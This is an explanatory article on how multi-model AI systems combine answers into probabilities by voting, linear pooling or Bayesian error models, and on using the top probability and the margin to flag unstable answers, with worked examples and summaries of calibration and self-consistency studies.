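# Flagging unstable answers in multi-model AI systems by top probability and margin

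## How do several models' answers become one set of probabilities?

A multi-model system puts the same question to several AI models, usually large language models, and combines their replies into one answer. For example, the AI search company Perplexity has a Model Council mode that runs a query through three models at once, then has another model write a single answer showing where the three agreed and disagreed, according to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*.

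Combining models can help because they get different questions wrong. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) gave nine small language models 1,560 test questions. The best model got 75.0% right, but at least one of the nine had the right answer on 94.3% of the questions. The hard part is picking out that answer. A plain majority vote scored 63.0%, twelve points below the best single model.

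The combined answer will sometimes be wrong, but checking every answer takes time and money. An inexpensive way to decide which answers to check is to compute a probability for each candidate answer and look at two numbers. The *top probability* is the probability of the leading answer, and the *margin* is the gap between that probability and the runner-up's. A low value of either suggests an *unstable answer*, one that a modest change in the samples, the models or their reported probabilities could replace. A *flag* is a rule that marks such an answer for further checking. Both numbers depend heavily on which of several methods the system uses to compute its probabilities.

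### From raw replies to candidates

The system first collects one or more answers from each model. Collecting several can help because a language model normally picks each next word partly at random and may answer the same question differently on a second run. A popular method called self-consistency samples one model repeatedly and returns its most common final answer. Answers can also change with the wording of the prompt. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that minor choices of prompt or model could shift the results of text-labelling tasks by 12 to 85 percentage points.

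Some systems collect probabilities as well as answers. On multiple-choice questions, a program can often read the probability that a model gives to each option letter. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, prompted each model to write a probability for every option. They rescaled the numbers to sum to one and used equal probabilities in the 0.77% of cases where the output was unreadable.

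Next the system merges equivalent answers into *candidates*. This is easy with numbers or option letters. With free text, the system has to merge "It's Paris" with "The capital of France is Paris" but keep "The capital of France is Madrid" separate, and the standard tools do this poorly. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested them on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns each text into a vector and compares the vectors, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact, because almost everything else in them matched. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another gave only 0.29 to pairs that stated the same fact at different lengths. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the question along with the answer, and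 it improved existing uncertainty measures in 120 of 126 comparisons.

A language model can also sort the answers into groups. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found this about 94% accurate on short factual questions. According to the paper, mistakenly splitting one answer into two lowers the apparent confidence, while merging different answers raises it. Suppose five models give three votes to A and one each to B and C, so A has 60% of the votes and leads by 40 points. If A's votes are split into groups of two and one, the leader has only 40% and its lead falls to 20 points. If A and B are merged, the leader has 80% and its lead rises to 60 points. Merging B and C instead leaves A at 60% but halves its lead to 20 points.

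### Three ways to assign the probabilities

This last step produces a *belief state*, the set of probabilities over candidates that the system computes from its models' answers. Here is the same example in more detail, with invented numbers. The middle columns show each model's own probabilities, and the last column shows its reliability, or how often it picks the right candidate.

| Model | Answer | A | B | C | Reliability |
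|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 4 | B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 5 | C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

**Vote shares.** The simplest rule divides the votes for a candidate by the total number of votes:

$$P(a) = \frac{\text{votes for } a}{N}$$

Answer A gets 0.60 of the vote, and B and C get 0.20 each. This rule needs only the models' answers, but it gives a weak model as much weight as a strong one. In *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts*, Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi (2026) worked out when this lowers accuracy. By their formula, if a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two weaker ones and all three err independently, the majority is less accurate than the strong model alone whenever the other two are each right less than 75% of the time.

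**The linear pool.** This is a weighted average of the models' own probabilities:

$$P(a) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(a), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $p_i(a)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to candidate $a$, and $w_i$ is the model's weight. Wang and colleagues use equal weights. They prefer the pool to a vote because a vote counts a model that puts 0.6 on an option the same as one that puts 0.99 on it. In the example, B gets (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.90 + 0.30)/5 = 0.46, A gets 0.35 and C gets 0.19. B now leads because models 1 to 3 chose A only narrowly over B.

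The weights can also come from a test. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, set aside a fifth of their questions, with known answers, to score each model. The score $s_i$ is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. Each model's weight is proportional to $e^{s_i}$, so a model scoring −0.3 gets about two and a half times the weight of one scoring −1.2.

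On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, voting among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4 got 87.0% right, compared with 86.0% for equal averaging and 88.0% for the weighted pool. Adding four more models of mixed strength lowered voting to 84.2% and equal averaging to 83.8%, while the weighted pool fell only to 87.8%, slightly below the best single model's 88.0%. Averaging had a clearer advantage in reducing confident errors. With all seven models, voting gave a wrong answer more than 0.7 probability on 5.0% of questions, compared with 1.8% for both equal averaging and the weighted pool.

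Equal averaging did slightly worse than voting in Zheng and Zhang's study but much better in Rozza and colleagues' study, at 71.4% against 63.0%. Rozza and colleagues used far smaller models and calculated probabilities from eight samples per model, while Zheng and Zhang used numbers the models reported about themselves. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) contrasts averaging with pooling rules that multiply probabilities. Averaging returns a compromise, while multiplying raises confidence when the sources agree. If two models each put 0.8 on "yes", their average is 0.8, but multiplying and rescaling gives 0.94.

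**Bayes' rule with error patterns.** Multiplication is also at the heart of a method that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 for human observers of unknown accuracy. Each rater gets an error table, whose entry $C^{(i)}_{k,l}$ is the probability that rater $i$ reports $l$ when the truth is $k$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible truth. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) writes it out for two language models; for any number of them it is

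$$P(k \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(k) \prod_i C^{(i)}_{k,\,l_i}$$

where $P(k)$ is the probability of $k$ before anyone answers and $l_i$ is the answer of model $i$. A belief state computed this way is a *posterior*.

The computer can estimate the error tables even without questions whose answers are known. It starts from a rough guess at the tables, uses them to compute a posterior for every question, re-estimates each model's table as though those posteriors were the truth, and repeats the last two steps until the numbers barely change. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM.

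Dawid–Skene needs a lot of data, though, because with $K$ possible answers it has to estimate $K(K-1)$ error probabilities for each model. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared it with a plain average for panels of language models that rated texts on a scale. On all three benchmarks, Dawid–Skene matched human ratings less well than the plain average when it had only 50 texts, but better when it had the full sets of 360 to 19,725 texts. Open-ended answers make the problem worse. *Best-of-∞* (2025) notes that answers in the AIME mathematics competition run from 0 to 999, so each model's table of error probabilities would need 1,000 rows.

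Rozza and colleagues therefore cut the table down to one number per model, its reliability $r_i$. When a model errs, they assume that it is equally likely to land on any of the other $m$ candidates. A vote from model $i$ then multiplies the relative odds of its candidate by

$$\frac{r_i\, m}{1 - r_i}$$

In the example $m$ is 2, so a vote from a model with reliability 0.5 multiplies a candidate's score by 2, a vote from a model with reliability 0.6 multiplies it by 3, and a vote from a model with reliability 0.9 multiplies it by 18. If all three candidates start equally likely, A scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, B scores 18 and C scores 3. Dividing each score by the total of 29 gives the posterior.

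| Method | A | B | C | Top probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 (A) | 0.40 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.46 (B) | 0.11 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.62 (B) | 0.34 |

Depending on the method, the same five replies produce two different top answers, with margins from 0.11 to 0.40. Voting and Bayes' rule produce different top answers with nearly the same probability. Flagging margins below 0.2 would flag this question under the linear pool but not under the other two methods.

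The Bayesian result is also less stable than its probability of 0.62 suggests. If models 1 to 3 have a reliability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, A scores 27 and leads again, by 0.56 to 0.38. Reliabilities are estimates, so errors of that size are to be expected. EM's errors are occasionally much larger. Rozza and colleagues refitted their method on all 84 three-model subsets of their nine models. Under one of the two settings they tried, 58 of the fits had an average accuracy of 15.8%, because EM had settled on a solution in which every model was usually wrong. Their preferred setting had no such failures and reached 76.9% accuracy with all nine models, about the same as weights learned from known answers.

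The multiplication also assumes that the models err independently, but *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that models with shared training data do not.

### Why 0.62 may not mean a 62% chance of being right

Probabilities are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are right. The usual test, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the fraction of answers that are right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. An error of zero is perfect, and 0.2 means the probabilities are off by 20 percentage points on average.

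None of the three formulas guarantees calibrated probabilities. The system that Rozza and colleagues built was 76.9% accurate, but its top probability averaged 0.991, with a calibration error of 0.223. This is partly because it counts eight samples from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence. If each of the five models in the example gave its answer eight times, with the same reliabilities, every factor would be raised to the eighth power. B's probability would rise from 0.62 to 0.998, even though the extra samples only repeat the same answers. B would still win, so a system like this can choose well even when its probabilities don't show which choices to doubt.

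Vote shares measure how often the models produce an answer, so a model that misreads a question the same way every time can give a wrong answer a high share. How closely frequency tracks correctness depends on the model and the task. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, measured self-consistency with five samples per question for three open models on three sets of arithmetic problems. Using the same formula, the calibration error of the vote share was an excellent 0.017 for Qwen2.5-7B on the GSM8K set, but 0.28 for Gemma-2-9B on a harder set related to GSM8K, where the model was right only about half the time.

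A common way to correct a raw score is to fit a simple curve, using questions with known answers, that converts the score into the observed rate of correct answers. This doesn't change which answer is chosen.

### When the right answer is not on the list

All three methods divide all the probability among the answers the models proposed. An answer that no model proposed gets zero, and if five models agree on a false answer, its vote share is 1.0. The probabilities can show which proposed answer has the most support, but not whether all of the proposed answers are wrong. Reweighting the answers cannot fix this, because their probabilities must still sum to one even if the correct answer is not among them.

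When a majority vote is wrong, the correct answer is often missing from the sampled responses. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 responses per question from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics problems. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, with a confidence interval of 32% to 56%.

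The remedy is an extra candidate that means "none of the proposed answers is right", known as the *null state*. DirEAG, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, shows how a system can give it a probability. It asks one model the same question five times, with prompts that push it towards anything from great caution to great confidence, and records an answer and a stated confidence each time. Stated confidence runs high under some prompts and low under others, so DirEAG first corrects each figure with a curve fitted on questions with known answers. Call the corrected confidence of reply $j$ $q_j$. The evidence for a candidate $a$, and for the null state ∅, is then

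$$E(a) = \frac{\eta}{K+1} + \sum_{j\,:\,\text{reply } j \text{ is } a} w_j q_j$$

$$E(\varnothing) = \frac{\eta}{K+1} + \beta + \gamma \sum_j w_j (1 - q_j)$$

and each probability is that state's share of the total evidence. $K$ is the number of candidates, and $\eta$ is a small starting allowance split evenly among all the states. The weight $w_j$ reflects how reliable the prompt has proved, $\beta$ is a fixed allowance for the null state, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly low confidence counts in its favour. So a confident reply adds to its own candidate, and whatever confidence it lacks goes towards "none of these". DirEAG learns all these settings from questions with known answers, treating the null state as the correct choice whenever the right answer is missing from the list.

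In the five-model example, the same arithmetic can use the probability that each model gave its own answer (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6) as its corrected confidence, with $\eta$, $\gamma$ and every weight set to 1 and $\beta$ set to 0. The evidence is then 1.85 for A, 1.15 for B, 0.85 for C and 2.15 for the null state, which gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.36. The null state, "none of these", has the highest probability, but DirEAG always returns one of the proposed answers. It would therefore still return A, with a top probability of 0.31 instead of the 0.60 given by the vote share. Finally, it puts the returned answer's probability through a second fitted curve of the kind described above.

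In Xu and colleagues' tests, the null state's average probability was, as intended, consistently higher when the right answer was missing from the list than when the final answer was correct. Compared with self-consistency, DirEAG had lower calibration error in eight of the nine pairings of model and problem set, but it was less accurate in six, including every pairing with Qwen or Gemma. On the hardest set, using DirEAG instead of self-consistency reduced Qwen's calibration error from 0.213 to 0.056 but also reduced its accuracy from 55.9% to 44.6%. With Mistral-7B, DirEAG was more accurate on all three sets.

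The accuracy seems to have been lost when the steered prompts replaced ordinary sampling, before any answers were combined, so the null state is probably not the cause. Xu and colleagues also tried simply counting the answers to the five steered prompts, and for Qwen on the hardest set this scored 43.9%, slightly below DirEAG. The confidence reports also contributed little to the calibration gain. Counting followed by a final fitted curve had a lower calibration error than the full method in four of the nine pairings, and DirEAG's error for Qwen on GSM8K was 0.03 with that curve but 0.43 without it. The calibration comparison with self-consistency is somewhat uneven, because its vote shares had no such curve applied.

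## What do the top probability and the margin each measure?

Let $p_1, p_2, p_3, \ldots$ be the probabilities in a belief state, in descending order. The top probability is $p_1$, and the margin is $p_1 - p_2$.

If the probabilities are calibrated, $1 - p_1$ is the chance that the leading answer is wrong. The margin measures how easily the runner-up could overtake it. For example, a leading answer at 0.52 has a 48% chance of being wrong whether its main rival has 0.45 or it has twelve rivals at 0.04 each. But a small change in the models' answers could put the rival at 0.45 ahead, while a rival at 0.04 would need a much larger change.

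With only two candidates, the runner-up's probability is $1 - p_1$, so the margin is $p_1 - (1 - p_1) = 2p_1 - 1$. The margin then gives no information beyond the top probability, and flagging margins below 0.15 is the same as flagging top probabilities below 0.575. With three or more candidates, answers with the same top probability can have different margins.

### When the two flags disagree

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system flags top probabilities below 0.5 and margins below 0.15.

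| Belief state | Top probability | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.45, 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.07 | Fails on margin only |
| 0.30, then seven candidates at 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Fails on top probability only |
| 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Passes both |

In the state that fails on margin, two competing answers hold 97% of the probability between them. The state that fails on top probability is *diffuse*, meaning it spreads its probability over many candidates and gives none of them a high probability. Its top answer is three times as probable as any other but still has a 70% chance of being wrong.

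With these two thresholds, the margin flag adds cases only when the top probability is between 0.5 and 0.575, so it adds fewer than this table might suggest. The runner-up can have at most $1 - p_1$, so the margin is always at least $2p_1 - 1$. Any answer with a top probability of 0.575 or above therefore meets the margin threshold of 0.15. If the top-probability threshold were 0.6, the margin flag would add no cases.

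The margin still helps describe the answers that fail on top probability. For example, (0.45, 0.44, 0.11) and the diffuse state in the table both have top probabilities below 0.5, but only the first is a close contest.

The top probability protects against a mistake that the margin can miss. Suppose that four of the seven candidates at 0.10 are really one answer in four wordings, which the system failed to merge. Their combined probability is 0.40, so the true leader is an answer that seemed to be 20 points behind. A leader above 0.5 can't lose its place this way, because all its rivals combined have less than half the probability.

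### What entropy blurs

Entropy is a common alternative that sums up the whole belief state in one number:

$$H = -\sum_a P(a) \log_2 P(a)$$

Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$ bits, when $K$ candidates are equally likely. The three belief states in the table have entropies of 1.16, 2.85 and 0.92 bits. The close contest's entropy is much closer to the safe answer's than to the diffuse state's.

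A threshold of 1 bit would still separate the close contest from the safe answer. But it would also flag a top answer at 0.70 with six alternatives at 0.05 each, because the small probabilities raise the entropy to 1.66 bits. That answer leads by 65 percentage points and is much less likely to be wrong than the top answer at 0.52, yet its entropy is higher.

Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos (2009) raised the same objection in *Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification*. They wanted to find the images that were hardest for a classifier so that a person could label those first. In their ten-class illustration, an image with two classes almost tied had an entropy of 1.34, while an image with a clearer leader had a higher entropy of 1.69 because of small probabilities on unlikely classes. They ranked images by margin instead, which worked much better than random selection once the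 classifier had enough labelled examples. When they started with as few as two labelled examples for a 100-class problem, the margin did no better than random selection at first because the classifier's probabilities were too poor to be useful.

Unlike the top probability and the margin, entropy also depends on how probability is spread among the lower-ranked candidates. The states (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3, then ten candidates at 0.02) have the same top probability and margin, but their entropies are 1.49 and 2.15 bits. This difference could matter to someone who has to work through all the alternatives, but it doesn't affect the chance that the top answer is wrong. Entropy thresholds are also hard to reuse across questions with different numbers of options, since the maximum is 2 bits for four options and 3.32 bits for ten.

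### How far can the probabilities move before the leader changes?

For the linear pool, the margin gives an exact guarantee. Suppose that model $i$'s probability for any candidate moves by at most $e_i$, whether because of a reworded prompt, a fresh sample or a compromised model. Wang and colleagues, in a study mainly about when a group of models should refer a question to a person, prove that the leader stays the same if

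$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\sum_i w_i e_i$$

where $w_i$ is the model's weight. The proof is short. Call the weighted sum $E$. Because the pool is a weighted average, no candidate's pooled probability can move by more than $E$. The leader therefore keeps at least $p_1 - E$. Every rival started at $p_2$ or below, so none can end above $p_2 + E$. The leader is still ahead if $p_1 - E > p_2 + E$, which is the same as a margin above $2E$. The factor of two allows for the leader falling while a rival rises.

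In the five-model example from the previous section, B led A in the pool by 0.46 to 0.35, a margin of 0.11. B stays ahead as long as the models' probabilities move by less than 0.055 on average. If every model shifts 0.06 from B to A, A leads by 0.41 to 0.40. The result is the same if only model 4 changes, lowering B from 0.90 to 0.60 and giving the difference to A.

The bound also covers voting, because a vote puts a probability of 1 on one answer. If $k$ of $N$ equally weighted votes change, $E$ is $k/N$, so the leader stays ahead when its *vote margin*, the leader's votes minus the runner-up's, is more than $2k$. Reversing a 3–2 result takes one changed vote, and reversing a 30–20 result takes six.

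To use the bound, a system needs values for the $e_i$. It could estimate them by asking each model several versions of the same question and recording how much its probabilities change. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every model moves towards the runner-up at once. Independent changes would partly cancel, so many top answers with smaller margins would also stay on top.

Bayes' rule gives no such guarantee, so a margin that would be fairly safe in a linear pool can be fragile under Bayes' rule, where the leader's safety depends on the ratio of the top two probabilities. In the five-model example, Bayes' rule gave B a margin of 0.34, which would take an average shift of at least 0.17 to overturn in a linear pool. But under Bayes' rule, raising the reliability of models 1 to 3 by 0.1 each was enough to put A ahead, because the three increases multiply together.

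Pooling also hides how much the models disagree. If all five models had reported 0.35 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.19 for C, the pool would be exactly the same as in the example, where model 4 gave B 0.90 and two other models gave it 0.30. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, therefore divide the margin by the spread of the individual models' probabilities:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{s_1 + s_2}$$

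$s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, across models, of the probabilities for the leader and the runner-up. In the five-model example, both are about 0.25, so $R$ is 0.22. If the models' probabilities had all been close to the average, with standard deviations of 0.02, $R$ would be 2.75.

Gillis and colleagues found that this ratio could be misleadingly high when the outputs were ambiguous and uncertain, so they brought the top probability back in. Their final uncertainty score is

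$$U = 1 - p_1\left(1 - e^{-R}\right)$$

The diffuse state from the table shows why this helps. If the models agree closely on it, with standard deviations of 0.01, $R$ is 10 and the leader looks very secure. But $U$ is still 0.70, because the leader has only 0.30 of the probability. For the five-model example, $U$ is 0.91.

Gillis and colleagues tested the score on image classifiers, so it may behave differently with language models. On a dataset with ten classes, it ranked the images almost exactly as measures based on the full distribution did, with a rank correlation above 0.985. Its match with measures that compare every pair of models was weaker on a dataset with 100 classes. They consider this a good thing because disagreement about unlikely classes shouldn't affect whether to trust the leading class.

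### How many samples does a lead need?

When computed from vote shares, the top probability is 0.60 and the margin is 0.20 for both a 3–2 split among five answers and a 30–20 split among fifty. But the larger sample is much better evidence that the models tend to give the leading answer more often than the other.

Suppose the samples are independent draws, and let $\theta$ be the leader's share of the votes in an unlimited number of samples. If every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely before sampling (a uniform prior), then after a 3–2 split, Bayes' rule gives $\theta$ a probability density proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)^2$. The probability that $\theta$ is above one half, and so that the leader is the more common answer, is 42/64, or about 0.66. The same calculation for a 30–20 split gives 0.92, although the top probability and margin are the same for both splits. A system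 that uses vote shares should therefore record the number of samples along with the two measures.

A system can also use this calculation to decide when to stop sampling. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) describes an earlier method, adaptive self-consistency, which starts from a prior with no information about the question and samples until confidence in the leading answer reaches a chosen threshold. Easy questions then need only a few samples. With the uniform prior above, four identical answers in a row give a confidence of 0.97, enough to stop at a 95% threshold.

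Huang and colleagues improve on this by using earlier questions to estimate how concentrated the model's answers usually are. The simplest case has two possible answers. If we know that the more common one appears 60% of the time, but not which one it is, we need a lead of eight votes to be 95% sure which it is. If its share is 90%, a lead of two votes is enough. In this two-answer case, the stopping rule depends only on the vote margin.

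With more than two answers, the exact calculation soon becomes too slow. Huang and colleagues prove that a system can do nearly as well by keeping three counts: the leader's, the runner-up's, and the total for everything else. When it knows the answer frequencies in advance, and the permitted chance of error $\delta$ is very small, the expected number of samples is approximately

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(p_1 - p_2)\log(p_1/p_2)}$$

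where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are now the true frequencies of the two commonest answers. As the margin shrinks, the cost rises roughly with the inverse of its square. If the belief states in the table were true answer frequencies, identifying the leader in the close contest would take about 22 times as many samples as in the diffuse state. More sampling quickly confirms that the diffuse leader is the commonest answer, but its share stays at 30%.

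Huang and colleagues also give an example of how counting only the most frequent answer can go wrong. Suppose past questions came in two kinds. The top two answers had frequencies of 0.51 and 0.10 in the first kind, and 0.49 and 0.48 in the second. If an answer to a new question turns up about half the time, it could be far ahead or almost tied, and its count alone barely separates the two possibilities. At very high confidence, a system that counts only the top answer would need more than 80 times as many samples on a question of the first kind as an older rule that compares the top two counts and uses no past questions.

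In a simulation with eight possible answers, where the two most common had frequencies of 0.5 and 0.2, the three-count rule needed an average of 12.4 samples at the 95% threshold, compared with 24.6 for adaptive self-consistency. The confidence from adaptive self-consistency was also far too high after one sample. Its uniform prior for two answers gave a confidence of 0.75, so with a 70% threshold it always stopped there, even though that sample was the most common answer only 50.4% of the time.

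These rules identify the answer a model gives most often, which can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested them on recorded answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, from Qwen-2.5-72B, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA-3.1-405B. At the 99% threshold, adaptive self-consistency found each model's most common answer essentially every time, but that answer was correct only 86% to 90% of the time. Extra samples often made little difference to accuracy. At the 95% threshold with GPT-4o mini, one version of the new rule stopped after a single sample and reached 85.5% accuracy, while adaptive self-consistency used 5.1 samples on average and reached 86.0%.

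Across these models, the most common answer was right on 87.6% of the questions, and one of the top two was right on 93.3%. So when the most common answer was wrong, the second most common was right nearly half the time. More samples from the same model would not have fixed those errors, because the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

### Where the two measures come from

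Both measures are much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the standard rule for the top probability, which is to reject (decline to classify) an input when its highest posterior probability is below a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to Chow's work in 1957. The rule produces the fewest errors for any given rejection rate. If a system can send only a tenth of its inputs to a person, sending the tenth with the lowest top probabilities removes the most expected errors.

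Chow's rule does not use the margin. If the posteriors are exactly right and every error is equally bad, the system needs only the top probability to judge the chance of error. But *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that the rule is no longer guaranteed to be the best one when the probabilities are estimates. This is the reason to look at the margin as well, since a narrow lead may come from errors in the estimates.

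Chow's rule rejects inputs that fall between known classes. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson distinguished this *ambiguity rejection* from *distance rejection*, which is for inputs that don't resemble any known class. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, explain that Dubuisson and Masson based distance rejection on a separate quantity, the input's overall probability density, which is low when the input is unlike the training data as a whole.

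Hendrickx and colleagues describe two reasons to reject an input: ambiguity, generally indicated by similar confidence in the top two classes, and novelty, indicated by fairly low confidence in the top class. Low confidence in the top class is a much less reliable sign of novelty when the probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose an input has a density of one in a million under class A and one in a billion under class B. It fits neither class, but if the classes were equally likely beforehand, A's posterior probability is 0.999. A multi-model system has the same weakness when every proposed answer is wrong, unless it includes a null state.

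Other researchers compared the leading classes. According to Le Capitaine and Frélicot, Frélicot and Dubuisson used the ratio of the second-highest value to the highest, and Horiuchi later used differences between successive posteriors, the first of which is the margin. Unlike Chow's rule with exact posteriors, the ratio rule does not minimise the expected loss from errors. In 2001 Scheffer and colleagues used the margin to choose which words in partly labelled documents a person should label next. This became known as margin sampling, and Joshi and colleagues later applied the same idea to images.

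### The token-level margin is a different measure

Some software reports a "probability margin" between tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes in, rather than between answers. At each step, the model gives a probability to each possible next token. CVS Health's *Probability Margin*, a documentation page for the uqlm software package, describes a score that takes the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens at each step and averages it over the whole response. The score uses only one response from one model.

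Averaging the margin over every token can hide uncertainty about the answer itself. Suppose a response has 20 tokens, and the gap between the top two probabilities is 0.98 at 19 of them but only 0.02 at the token that gives the answer. The reported margin is 0.93, even though the top two answers were almost equally likely. The margin can also be low when the answer is not in doubt, because the probability may be split between two phrasings, such as "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

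## How well do the flags pick out wrong answers?

A flag is useful if wrong answers tend to get lower top probabilities or margins than right ones. Researchers test this on questions with known answers, mostly using two measures.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The *risk–coverage curve* shows the error rate among the answers a system keeps (the risk) as it keeps a larger share of all answers (the coverage), starting with the least doubtful.

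Suppose five answers have top probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and only the first and third are right. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the lower probability in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. The error rate is zero if we keep only the first answer, 50% if we keep the first two, 33% if we keep the first three and 60% if we keep all five.

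AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so badly calibrated probabilities can still have a high AUROC. It also doesn't measure how many errors remain among the kept answers, which depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with.

### When one model agrees with itself

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three "runners" on a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and the AIME mathematics competition.

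Ding scored each result by the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer. That share is the top probability of a belief state built from one model's vote shares. Ding did not test the margin or combine votes from different models.

Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the rank correlation between this share and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Answers with more agreement tended to be right more often, but the link was weak, especially on GPQA, where no correlation exceeded 0.38. The table shows the results an 80% agreement threshold would have given on GPQA.

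| Model | Wrong overall | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, setting aside the 23% of results below the threshold would lower the error rate by only four percentage points. The same threshold would lower it by 14 points for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the smaller models, but it was no more accurate than mini. Ding suggested that training after the initial learning phase may make a model settle on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

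Many of the errors were also repeatable. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who tried the question.

Other signs of confidence did no better than agreement. On 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its own answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance.

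**Shuffling the options.** A model can give the same answer repeatedly because it favours certain positions in the list of options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, put the options in two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each order. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The most common answer had the same content in all the orders on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. A high vote share under one ordering is therefore weak evidence that the answer is stable.

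Ding ran a smaller check on three of Anthropic's Claude models, with 10 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7's samples reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. At that level of agreement, the error rate was 20% for Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, and 43% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest. As with GPT-4.1, the model with the most consistent answers was not the most accurate.

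The check is also relevant to systems that combine models from different companies. When GPT-4.1 and Haiku both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions. GPT-4.1 matched Sonnet on 10 of 14 such questions and Opus on 6 of 12. Chance alone would produce matches on 27% to 38% of these questions, given how often each model picks each letter. The match rate was statistically significantly above chance for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

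The runners did not record model versions or dates, so Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 GPQA questions with known versions. GPT-4.1 again answered more consistently than mini, at the same accuracy. Some GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which inflates the count of confident errors. The main study did not cover open-ended writing, code or models trained to reason at length before answering. The Claude models did reason internally, but Ding could not control how randomly they sampled.

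### Why wrong answers attract so much agreement

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data to see where agreement on wrong answers comes from. Their results for the GPT-4.1 models therefore do not independently confirm Ding's.

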